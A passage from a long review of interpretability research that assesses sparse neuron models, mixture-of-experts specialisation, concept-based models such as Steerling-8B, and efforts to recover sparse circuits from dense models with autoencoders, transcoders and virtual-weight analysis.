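The sorting test may make the sparse model look somewhat more interpretable than it is. Its neurons are active on about one token in a thousand, so ten passages that don't activate a neuron will seldom resemble the ten that do, and even a vague description could be enough to tell them apart. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand, at several levels of activation, and found a specific concept for each. One responds to "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing", and another to the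 colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising.

They then looked for circuits behind 16 predictions, including the "eat" example. For 15 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep at least 95 per cent of the original probability, with circuits ranging from three to 49 neurons and a median of 12. A small circuit can still be only part of the explanation. Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them leaves about 90 per cent of the probability, so other neurons must be able to produce the same prediction.

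These circuits are less impressive than a median of 12 out of 40,960 neurons suggests. With eight neurons active in each of five layers for each token, a ten-token prompt can activate at most 400, so the search starts from only hundreds of candidates. This also weakens the control in which removing 11 random neurons barely changed the probability of "eat", because only about one such set in ten would contain an active neuron.

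Each circuit also explains only one prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues looked for circuits that work on every prompt in a task. Korznikov and colleagues don't report circuit sizes for a dense model, so it is unclear how much the activity limit helped. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so small neuron circuits may not require TopK.

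### Compressing a readable layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used the Sparse Transformer to study how readable neurons become polysemantic. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs as the middle layer's MLP, which has 8,192 neurons, when given the same inputs. This is called distillation, and the original MLP is the teacher and the smaller one is the student. The student's squared error was about 8 per cent of the variation in the teacher's output, so it copied the layer fairly well.

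To find which student neurons corresponded to each teacher neuron, they averaged the student's activity over all the tokens on which that teacher neuron was active. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total. In reverse, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the teacher's average activity when a typical student neuron was active. The two figures are consistent, because the teacher has eight times as many neurons as the student and 20 × 8 is 160.

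In one student neuron, for example, the four strongest teacher neurons in the mix respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and they promote body parts, verbs, words such as "again", and expressions of time. The student's weights reflect the mixture too. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher neurons' weights in proportion to their influence on each student neuron and compared the result with that neuron's real weights. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the matches.

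This is some of the best evidence that compressing features from real text produces polysemantic neurons, since earlier tests used features invented by researchers. The figure of 150 is less certain because it measures which neurons are active together, not which ones cause the student neuron's activity. Eight teacher neurons are active on each token, so a student neuron that copies only one of them will also appear linked to the other seven.

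The same problem affects a finding that seems to contradict the toy models. Pairs of teacher neurons that were often active together appeared to share more student neurons than pairs that rarely were, although the theory predicts that features share neurons more easily when they seldom occur together. But two teacher neurons that are active on the same tokens will have similar averages wherever the student stores them, so they could appear to share student neurons even if they don't. The student was also trained only to imitate one layer, and an ordinary dense model trained to predict text might divide up its neurons differently.

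### The price in width

Limiting activity raises the loss, and widening the layers lowers it again. Korznikov and colleagues measured this trade-off with 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths and five limits (including no limit), and fitted the formula

L = c · M^α · K^β, with c = 1.696, α = −0.038 and β = −0.015.

L is the loss on held-out stories, M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and K is the number of neurons that may be active at a time. If K falls by some factor, M has to grow by that factor raised to the power β/α, or about 0.395, to keep the loss the same. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight therefore requires a layer 8^0.395, or about 2.3, times as wide.

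That modest requirement applies when comparing two models that are already very sparse. Matching a dense model requires more, because the main sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one with the same loss. The formula is also approximate. It predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main sparse model, which reached 1.466, and the difference is about two-thirds of what the model would gain from doubling its width.

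Some of the added width is lost to dead neurons, which are active on fewer than one token in a million. They made up 3.5 per cent of the main model but 22.9 per cent of the model with twice the width and the same limit of eight, so doubling the width added only about 60 per cent more working neurons. A neuron outside the top eight has no effect on the output, so training can't improve it, and in a wider layer more neurons may never enter the top eight. The share of dead neurons rose even though the procedure reset inactive neurons to random weights every 1,000 steps. Allowing 16 active neurons instead of eight lowered the share to 15.7 per cent. If the share keeps rising with width, a growing part of the extra width required by the formula will be wasted.

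The 35 models test how capability changes with width but not how readability does, so even a perfect formula would leave the main question open. The description scores cover one sparse model and three dense ones, so they can't show whether a sparse model's neurons get harder to read as it grows. All 35 models also share the same depth and training stories. Korznikov and colleagues say that models of this size can't represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. A large model's neurons would have to represent such features too, and some may be hard to put into words even if each has its own neuron.

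### Switching off blocks of neurons

A TopK layer has to compute every neuron's sum before it can find the largest eight. A mixture of experts avoids most of that work, because the router chooses a few experts before any of their neurons run. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that every model with a published architecture in the top ten of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares AI models, was a mixture of experts. But a mixture of experts limits activity much less tightly than TopK does, since about 55,000 neurons in each of Kimi K3's expert layers can be active at once.

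Splitting a network into experts can still reduce superposition, at least in toy models. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, gave toy networks 100 features to store in 20 dimensions. One network was dense, and the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored more features than it had dimensions, while the divided ones stored closer to one feature per dimension, and superposition decreased as the number of experts rose. A feature overlaps only with others in the same expert, so routing features to different experts reduces interference.

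Their abstract suggests that this might make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but the dense network had a lower error at every level of feature sparsity they tested. The gap narrowed, though, as the number of experts grew. They use "monosemantic" to mean that a feature's direction doesn't overlap with those of other features, which doesn't guarantee that it lines up with a neuron. Even by that standard, 461 of 1,000 experts in a larger set of toy models had no monosemantic features when the models were trained from ordinary random weights.

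Chaudhari and colleagues describe a design that would remove superposition entirely by giving each combination of features that can occur together its own expert. If there were 100 features and three were present at a time, the design would need 161,700 experts. Real models have far more features and far fewer experts, so each expert has to handle many combinations.

### Neurons inside real experts

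Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. They used sparse probing, the method Gurnee and colleagues had applied to dense models, on 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and ordinary prose. A single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model was often enough to detect a concept almost perfectly, while single neurons in dense models did much worse.

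More parameters don't seem to explain the result. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture of experts that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion. Sparser routing was also associated with cleaner neurons. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts per token, did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

However, the comparison favours mixtures of experts in two ways. The researchers kept the best result from any expert in any layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while a dense model has only one MLP per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. The original dataset had equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but the tokens routed to a given expert can be unbalanced. If nine in ten of them contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept gets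 an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Unless the researchers restored the balance, some of the high scores may reflect how the router distributed the tokens.

The study also starts from a concept and looks for the neuron that best matches it, a method that tends to find readable neurons, as it did in dense models. So it shows that mixtures of experts contain some very readable neurons, but not that most of their neurons are readable.

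### What a whole expert means

Herbst and colleagues then treated each expert as a single unit. For every expert in 14 layers from three models, they collected the 20 passages where it changed the residual stream most, and had a language model use them to describe the expert in one sentence. A second model used the description to distinguish ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which it wasn't. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX.

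The researchers also had a language model write new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE, and checked the sentences by hand. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences meant for other experts, the router skipped it 80 per cent of the time. That second result adds little, because OLMoE runs only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer and so skips the average expert for 87.5 per cent of tokens anyway.

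The descriptions did much worse on a harder test. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applied the same labelling method to OLMoE and to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and got average F1 scores of 0.305 and 0.383. The test used 15 passages that activated the expert and 85 that didn't, and the active ones weren't limited to the strongest cases. Always answering yes scores 0.67 on the earlier test and 0.26 on this one, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the low scores suggest that a short description of an expert's strongest activity misses much of what it does.

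Lasy and colleagues think this is because most experts handle several unrelated things. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average. Twenty random features would fall into about 17, so experts are loosely themed. One expert responds to C++ preprocessor directives and also to herbs and spices. Descriptions that listed an expert's different uses scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b.

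Superposition may explain such odd pairings. Code and recipes rarely appear together, so an expert can handle both with little interference. Training may also encourage such pairings, because developers usually penalise models for using some experts much more than others. When a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the model then has to spread it over all the experts, which splits up each subject.

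Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so a feature's activation, before the autoencoder's cut-off, divides exactly into contributions from each expert:

fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ.

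Here uⱼ is the output of expert j, gⱼ is the weight the router gives it, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the autoencoder's weights and bias for feature i. An expert dominates a feature if it supplies at least a fifth of the feature's positive contributions on average. Between 57 and 62 per cent of features had exactly one dominant expert. In the middle of the three layers, the largest contributor supplied 51 per cent of a feature's activation on average, while the largest router weight averaged only 23 per cent. So the concentration comes mostly from what the experts compute rather than how heavily the router weights them.

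The two findings are compatible because a feature can depend mainly on one expert even though that expert also serves thousands of other features. With about a million features and 128 experts per layer, each expert dominates roughly 9,000 to 11,000 features on average. Zhuo and colleagues found recognisable themes in most of these sets, such as Java or front-end web code. They displayed the themes as word clouds, which emphasise the most common words and can make a set look more uniform than it is.

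Ye and colleagues accept that single experts are polysemantic, so they study the path each token takes through the experts. For each token, they recorded the top-ranked expert in each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens that followed the same path usually had related meanings, even across languages, as with "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. But a path can be easy to interpret because it is so specific, and with 32 experts per layer there are 32⁹ (about 35 trillion) possible paths, too many for anyone to read.

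Other evidence suggests that the routers of large models don't sort text by subject in a way people would recognise. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that the deeper layers of five models used nearly the same experts for unrelated inputs, especially in models trained to reason.

None of these studies includes a model at frontier scale. The largest model that Ye and colleagues examined has 106 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 26 times as many. Herbst and colleagues expect their findings to hold in larger models with similarly sparse routing, but they didn't have the hardware to test this.

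### Many more, much smaller experts

If experts are polysemantic because there are too few of them, one remedy is to add many more. In 2025, Park and colleagues did this with Monet, which raises the number of experts to about the size of a model's vocabulary. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows. The same year, Yang and colleagues introduced MoE-X, which instead reduces how many neurons are active inside the experts. It uses wide experts with ReLU neurons and a router that favours experts likely to have few active neurons.

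An expert can be as small as a single neuron. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies rank-1 experts, which each read one direction in the residual stream and write one back. It reports that these experts have clear meanings and that changing them steers the model's output in the expected way. When the same token appeared in different contexts, 86 per cent of the experts it went through were different. At this size, choosing a few experts is almost the same as keeping a few neurons with TopK, except that a separate router makes the choice.

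Companies have a financial reason to use more experts, but only up to a point. Lasy and colleagues say that making routing readable this way takes more experts than scaling laws recommend for a given training budget, and more than the best open models have. Kimi K3 has many more experts per layer than the 32 to 128 in the models Ye and colleagues studied, but each expert still contains thousands of neurons.

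## Do models built to be interpretable stay so at billions of parameters?

Models built to be interpretable remain only partly interpretable at billions of parameters. The largest language model built around named concepts appears to be Steerling-8B, which the American start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters and still shows which labelled topics contributed to each word, but not how it arrived at those topics. Most of what shapes a word may have no label. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with dense weights and does not claim to explain its individual neurons. Only the last step before the output is made readable.

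### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck for classification in 2020. The network first estimates a value for each concept on a list that people have chosen, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might estimate "red breast", "hooked beak" and "long tail" from a photograph and choose the species by a weighted sum of the three. A user can see which concept contributed most to the prediction and correct its estimate if it is wrong. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the species.

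If two species match on all three concepts and differ only in size, this classifier can't tell them apart using the concepts as labeled. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loss of accuracy as a common problem with bottlenecks. Training can get around it by encoding size in the score for another concept, such as setting "red breast" to 0.91 for large birds and 0.87 for small ones. The score then carries information that isn't part of its label, which researchers call concept leakage.

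Designers can instead add an unlabelled channel beside the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this on animal classification with an incomplete list of concepts. The models with the extra channel beat a linear classifier given the correct concepts, so the channel probably supplied information missing from the list. When the list was complete, the gains over existing bottleneck models were small.

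No list of concepts comes close to covering everything in language. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built one concept bottleneck model for classifying text and another for generating it. They report that their classifiers match and sometimes beat ordinary ones. For sorting news stories, the concepts included world, sport, business and technology news. Knowing that a story is about sport doesn't determine its next word, and Madsen and colleagues consider such concepts far too narrow for a general language model.

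Text generation therefore needs an unlabelled path too. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes a design that uses adversarial training to remove concept-related information from that path. This stops the path from duplicating the concepts, but most of the prediction could still go through it.

Concept bottleneck models have reached billions of parameters in the narrower field of protein design. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes protein sequence models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters and more than 700 concepts. The paper reports that they predict sequences about as well as ordinary models, and it lists the need for labelled training data as a main limitation.

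### Word senses and codes

Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, use word senses instead of named concepts. The model learns 16 vectors for each word, and its output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors for the words so far:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αᵢⱼₗ sₗ(xⱼ).

Here sₗ(xⱼ) is the l-th sense vector of word xⱼ, and αᵢⱼₗ is its weight in the sum. The sum feeds directly into the output layer, so a sense vector promotes the same next words in every context. One sense of "science" might promote "fiction" and another "biology". A researcher can interpret a sense by listing the words it promotes.

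Everything that reaches the output passes through these sense vectors. But an ordinary dense transformer interprets the sentence and calculates each vector's weight, so people can read the senses but not the reasons for using one rather than another. The main model had 170 million parameters and matched the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model.

Codebook features, another design without labels, restrict a network's internal activity to a learned vocabulary of discrete codes. The codes can sit at many points inside the network, so researchers could in principle trace how one code leads to another, which they can't do with Backpacks. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* says the published results cover only relatively small models and a limited set of tasks.

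### How Steerling-8B is built

Guide Labs first needed a much longer list of concepts. Its Atlas system used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags. Atlas then grouped and filtered these tags into 33,732 concepts covering subject matter and tone. A smaller model used this list to label all 11 billion passages in the training text.

To check the names, people rated how well each one fitted a concept's characteristic words, without knowing its source. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names of closely related but wrong concepts averaged 2.72. This pilot on a sample of concepts supports the names, but it does not show that the trained model uses each concept as its name suggests.

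Steerling-8B has 32 transformer layers and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code. It generates text by diffusion, filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. After the last layer, a concept module splits the residual stream, here called the hidden state h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The named part, k, adds up the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by its activation between 0 and 1. The unnamed part, u, does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two miss. Since the output layer is linear, the score for any token y splits in the same way:

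ℓ_y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is that token's row in the output matrix. If a concept for tenancy law has an activation of 0.9 and its direction adds 3 to the score of "eviction" at full strength, it contributes exactly 2.7. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

Changing a concept can change the text in the expected direction. *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026) describes a test with a prompt about the most important thing to consider when renting a flat. The model first recommended location. Turning up the concept for legal relations between tenants and landlords made it write about paying rent on time and eviction. Turning the concept up further reduced the text to repeated tokens.

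### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues later reported 87.6 per cent for the base model and 89.3 per cent for the version trained to follow instructions. All three figures include both named and unnamed concepts.

Morishige seems to give the only separate figure for named concepts, 7 to 18 per cent per token. It comes from an informal test on one sentence, "Python is a popular programming language", so it is weak evidence for text in general. The test also shows how labels can mislead. On "popular", the strongest concept was about being popular or famous, as expected, but on "Python" its characteristic words were programming terms such as "TypeInfo".

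Madsen and colleagues' measure can also overstate how much the concepts contribute, because it adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the named concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 8 and the remainder adds 1. The concept module's measured share is then 18/19, or 95 per cent, although it supplies only 2 of the net 3 points.

People can try to name the unnamed concepts by looking at the words each one promotes. This is much like labelling the features of an ordinary dense model, and it raises the same doubts about whether a label is complete.

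The missing labels matter when researchers use the model to explain behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes an experiment in which examples in the prompt made Steerling-8B more overconfident. Even when the examples were medical, the named concepts whose contributions changed most were mainly about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. That is a useful clue, but the ranking leaves out the unnamed concepts, which may have changed more.

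### Information around and inside the labels

The remainder lets information bypass the concepts. It is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, h. When the model runs normally, the output layer therefore receives exactly what it would have received without a concept module. Unlike a strict bottleneck, the module separates each part's contribution to the prediction without blocking any information.

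An earlier Guide Labs paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), described a stricter design in which the output layer receives only the named and unnamed parts. Madsen and colleagues later tested this design at about 1.5 billion parameters and kept the remainder because dropping it hurt performance. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, was about 31 per cent without the remainder and 36 per cent with it.

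Guide Labs also says that removing the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because training randomly suppressed the remainder, so the finished model had learned to work without it, and the unnamed concepts can carry much of the same information. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the named concepts account for the model's performance.

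Leakage inside the labels is harder to detect. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels during training, so that the model couldn't encode extra information in those values. But the model has to work without those labels after training, so they reduced the substitutions to half during pretraining and to none by the end of the next stage.

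In a smaller model, phasing out the correct labels too early made the concepts match their names much less closely. Another language model rated the match from 1 to 5, based on the words each concept most promotes. The average was about 2.6 when the labels disappeared during pretraining and 3.7 when half the substitutions remained. The finished base model scored 3.77.

That score can't rule out leakage, because a sports concept could promote only sporting words while how strongly it activated depended on gender. A direct test would compare passages with identical correct labels and check whether the concepts' activations still revealed other information. None of the four measures that Madsen and colleagues track makes this comparison.

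One of the four does measure overlap between the named and unnamed parts, though it detects only linear relationships. The measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after instruction training, so the two parts are less separate in the version that people are most likely to talk to. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that a user's message and the model's answer may express quite different concepts, which makes the concepts harder to predict.

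### What happens before the concepts

The readable part of the model, its concept module, runs after all 32 layers. If the model works out that a tenant has missed a payment, that the lease allows eviction and that the next word should therefore be "eviction", it does so in the dense layers. The concept module then shows only that tenancy law contributed to the word. The concepts feed into the output rather than into one another, so readers can't trace the argument through them.

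A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. This is wrong at the final step, because each concept's contribution is part of the token's score. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, because the model could select "eviction" in layer 20 and then activate the tenancy concept because it fits the word.

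Madsen and colleagues' steering tests, which add a concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers, give some support to that worry. After pretraining, many of the less common concepts stayed almost inactive however strongly they were steered. The developers attribute this to the model not having been trained with such changes, but it may also be that the earlier layers weren't using those directions in their calculations.

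Steering improved after short training phases that rewarded the right response. On scales from 0 to 2, steered text then averaged 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. With the earlier version of the model, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality. Because the model learned to respond to steering, the improvement is weak evidence of how the layers normally reach a decision.

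Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages related to its output. Guide Labs' announcement describes them as the data that "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues claim only that the passages are similar to it. The system searches for passages with related meanings and doesn't test whether removing them from the training data would have changed the output.

### What the concepts cost

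Steerling-8B is weaker than most of the ordinary models of similar size its developers compared it with. The results in the two columns below come from different sets of tests.

| Model | Base version, average of seven tests | Instruction-trained version, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
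| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points behind. Madsen and colleagues note that those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute for training. They also trained on different data, and most generate text from left to right, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the concepts. All of these models are far from the frontier. Steerling-8B's instruction-trained version scores 29.5 per cent on the full GPQA science test, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing and far below Kimi K3's score on the harder Diamond questions.

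Madsen and colleagues measured the concept module's effect on loss more directly by training small models with and without it on the same data. They conclude that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed regardless of scale. However, their fitted curves for models that write from left to right show the penalty shrinking over the range they tested. The lowest loss for a given amount of computing, C, fell as C^−0.070 with concepts and C^−0.060 without.

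The developers attribute the shrinking penalty to the smallest models, in which the concept module takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. If so, the shrinking should stop at larger sizes. In another fit, the limit on loss is lower for models with concepts (1.19) than for ordinary ones (1.86), which would mean that concepts eventually improve prediction, but the uncertainty in these limits is large. The experiments show that the penalty wasn't growing at small sizes, but a firm answer at 8 billion parameters would require comparing Steerling-8B with a matched model without concepts, which the developers don't report.

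All four interpretability measures also improved as the small models used more computing. Steerling-8B roughly continued these trends, though a slightly lower share went through the concept module than predicted (87.6 instead of 91.5 per cent) and named and unnamed concepts overlapped less.

More pretraining didn't always help Steerling-8B, however. The match between concepts and names peaked in the first third of pretraining, and the overlap rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the overlap to heavier masking and fewer correct labels late in the run, and a later training stage partly reversed it. Developers may therefore have to keep adjusting the training to keep the model readable, even with the concepts built in.

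### Wiring inspired by the brain

Other designers borrow from the brain, as the worm-inspired driving network did, and don't name any concepts in advance. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark gave each neuron a position in space and made long connections costly. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, adds a penalty to the prediction error that is roughly

λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two neurons, wᵢⱼ is the weight joining them and λ sets how much length matters. The method also swaps neurons' positions when that shortens the wiring. Neurons that work together end up close to one another, and many unneeded connections shrink to almost nothing.

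On small tasks such as mathematical formulas and modular arithmetic, the resulting networks separated into modules that people could see in a diagram. People could read the steps between units as well as the units. But these networks were tiny, so the results are weak evidence about whether a language model's modules would be equally distinct.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), from the company Pathway, describes much larger language models built from neurons that interact through local connections. It reports that versions with 10 million to 1 billion parameters perform about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size. It also reports that only a few neurons are active at a time, and that certain connections strengthen when the text mentions a particular concept.

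If that holds up, the connections that Pathway examined can be read individually. The design has no list of named concepts, so it has no labels for information to leak around, but someone still has to find out what each connection means. A connection that strengthens whenever a text mentions money could be useful for monitoring, but it wouldn't show what the model does with that information.

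## Can a sparse, readable network be recovered from a dense one?

Researchers have recovered readable parts of dense models, including commercial ones, but have yet to recover a whole network that is both sparse and readable. Doing so would largely remove the conflict between capability and readability, because developers could train an ordinary model and interpret it afterwards, without forcing most of its weights to zero or passing every prediction through named concepts.

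The hope of recovering a sparse network comes from the theory of superposition, in which a dense network simulates a larger, sparser one. Someone who knew which direction represented each feature could rewrite the network's weights as connections between features instead of neurons. The rewritten network would be far bigger, but if each feature depends on only a few others, most of its connections should be unnecessary, and people could follow the rest.

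### Dictionaries and attribution graphs

The first step is to find the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses autoencoders with up to 262,000 features on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google.

A transcoder replaces a block's computation instead of only describing its activations. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all the later ones. Anthropic used this design in 2025 to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. To draw a graph, researchers run the model on one prompt and hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at the values they took on that run. Each feature's effect on the next is then a multiplication, and the graph shows the strongest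 effects. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked "Dallas" to features for Texas, and those to features that promote "Austin".

Dictionaries never reproduce a layer exactly. According to Braun and colleagues, GPT-4 with one layer replaced by its autoencoder predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its pretraining compute. Researchers usually add the missing part back as an unexplained error term, which preserves the model's output.

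The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger one, a feature for commas might split into separate features for commas in contracts, commas in recipes and so on. Braun and colleagues trained transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 features on a small language model, and the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the total. At the extreme, a transcoder could have one feature for every passage in the training text, which would reproduce the model's behaviour without explaining it. A related fault is absorption, in which a feature for words beginning with "t" does not activate on "tiger" because a feature for tigers activates instead.

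Attribution graphs leave further gaps. Gao and colleagues point out that Anthropic's graphs don't fully explain why an attention head attends where it does. Braun and colleagues note that nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, because the graph records how strongly one feature influenced another but not the rule connecting them. The graph can also understate an influence. If a head already gives one token nearly all its attention, a small change to the head's input makes almost no difference, so the graph shows a weak link even where removing the input would have a large effect.

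Each graph also covers only one prompt. Describing the whole model requires connections that hold on every prompt, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku many of these connections link features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

### Connections that exist by accident

Such connections are a side effect of squeezing many features into a short residual stream. In the pentagon of five features described earlier, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31. If one part of a network writes feature 1 and a later part reads feature 2, a connection of 0.31 joins them even if the features are unrelated. Researchers call the connection between two features a virtual weight, because the model doesn't store it as a separate number. A virtual weight that is useless or harmful is called an interference weight.

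In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a model small enough to analyse completely. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Its inputs and outputs are tokens, which need no interpretation, so they only had to replace the MLP, for which they used a transcoder with 4,096 features. The model also has no normalisation, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of the original matrices.

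The model has 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary and 1,024 positions in its context, for a total of 5,120 possible inputs. Connecting each input to each possible next token takes 21 million weights. The connections to and from the transcoder's features and through the four attention heads bring the total to about 331 million, more than a hundred times the original model's parameter count.

For example, when the model has read "ACETYLCHOLIN", the last token is "IN" and the correct next token is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token points to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. If training could have set the weight directly, nothing would have made it large. It is large only because "IN" and "utions" share the same 256 dimensions with everything else.

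The model still predicts "E", because other paths outvote "utions". To capture this, Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w leading to the score of token j, it is

½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the activity of the source, pⱼ is the probability the model gives token j, and E is an average over the training text. Suppose w and s are both 1. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.3, the result is 0.105. If it gives the token a probability of 0.0001, the result is 0.00005, about 2,000 times smaller. A large weight can therefore be almost irrelevant if the token it promotes is never plausible when its source is active. The second score, helpfulness, is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. It is negative for a harmful weight.

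The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations of "IN" in capitals. But size isn't always misleading. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text are on the pieces that make up Chinese characters, and they are helpful.

Deleting many of the virtual weights raised the model's loss only slightly from 3.38 nats. Deleting the least effective 70 per cent raised it by 0.01 nats, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07.

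The surviving 15 per cent is still far too large to read. It contains about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1 per cent of the virtual weights, roughly the original model's size, the predictions became much worse. A better way of choosing which weights to delete probably wouldn't help much, because 48 per cent of a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights lowered the loss on average. Even keeping only those whose benefit was statistically clear would leave tens of millions.

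The team estimates that 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, supply 90 per cent of that benefit. That is still nearly three times the original parameter count, and the estimate assumes that the benefits of separate weights add up. Supplying 99 per cent takes about 45 million weights.

Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units rather than the idea of a hidden sparse network. If the model sorts tokens into languages, for example, one connection from "French word" might replace thousands of connections from individual French tokens. Several of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has found better units, and the result is discouraging given how simple the model is. The model was still improving when training stopped after only about 98 million tokens, so a fully trained one might have a different share of useful weights.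 Measuring helpfulness also took a lot of computation even at this size, and Turner and colleagues say their scores don't scale well to frontier models.

### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they believed circuits built from neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues argue that this belief came partly from measuring neurons at the wrong point in the network and with a poor method. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that dictionaries introduce.

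The test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 neurons. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to prefer "does" to "do". The measure, m, is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

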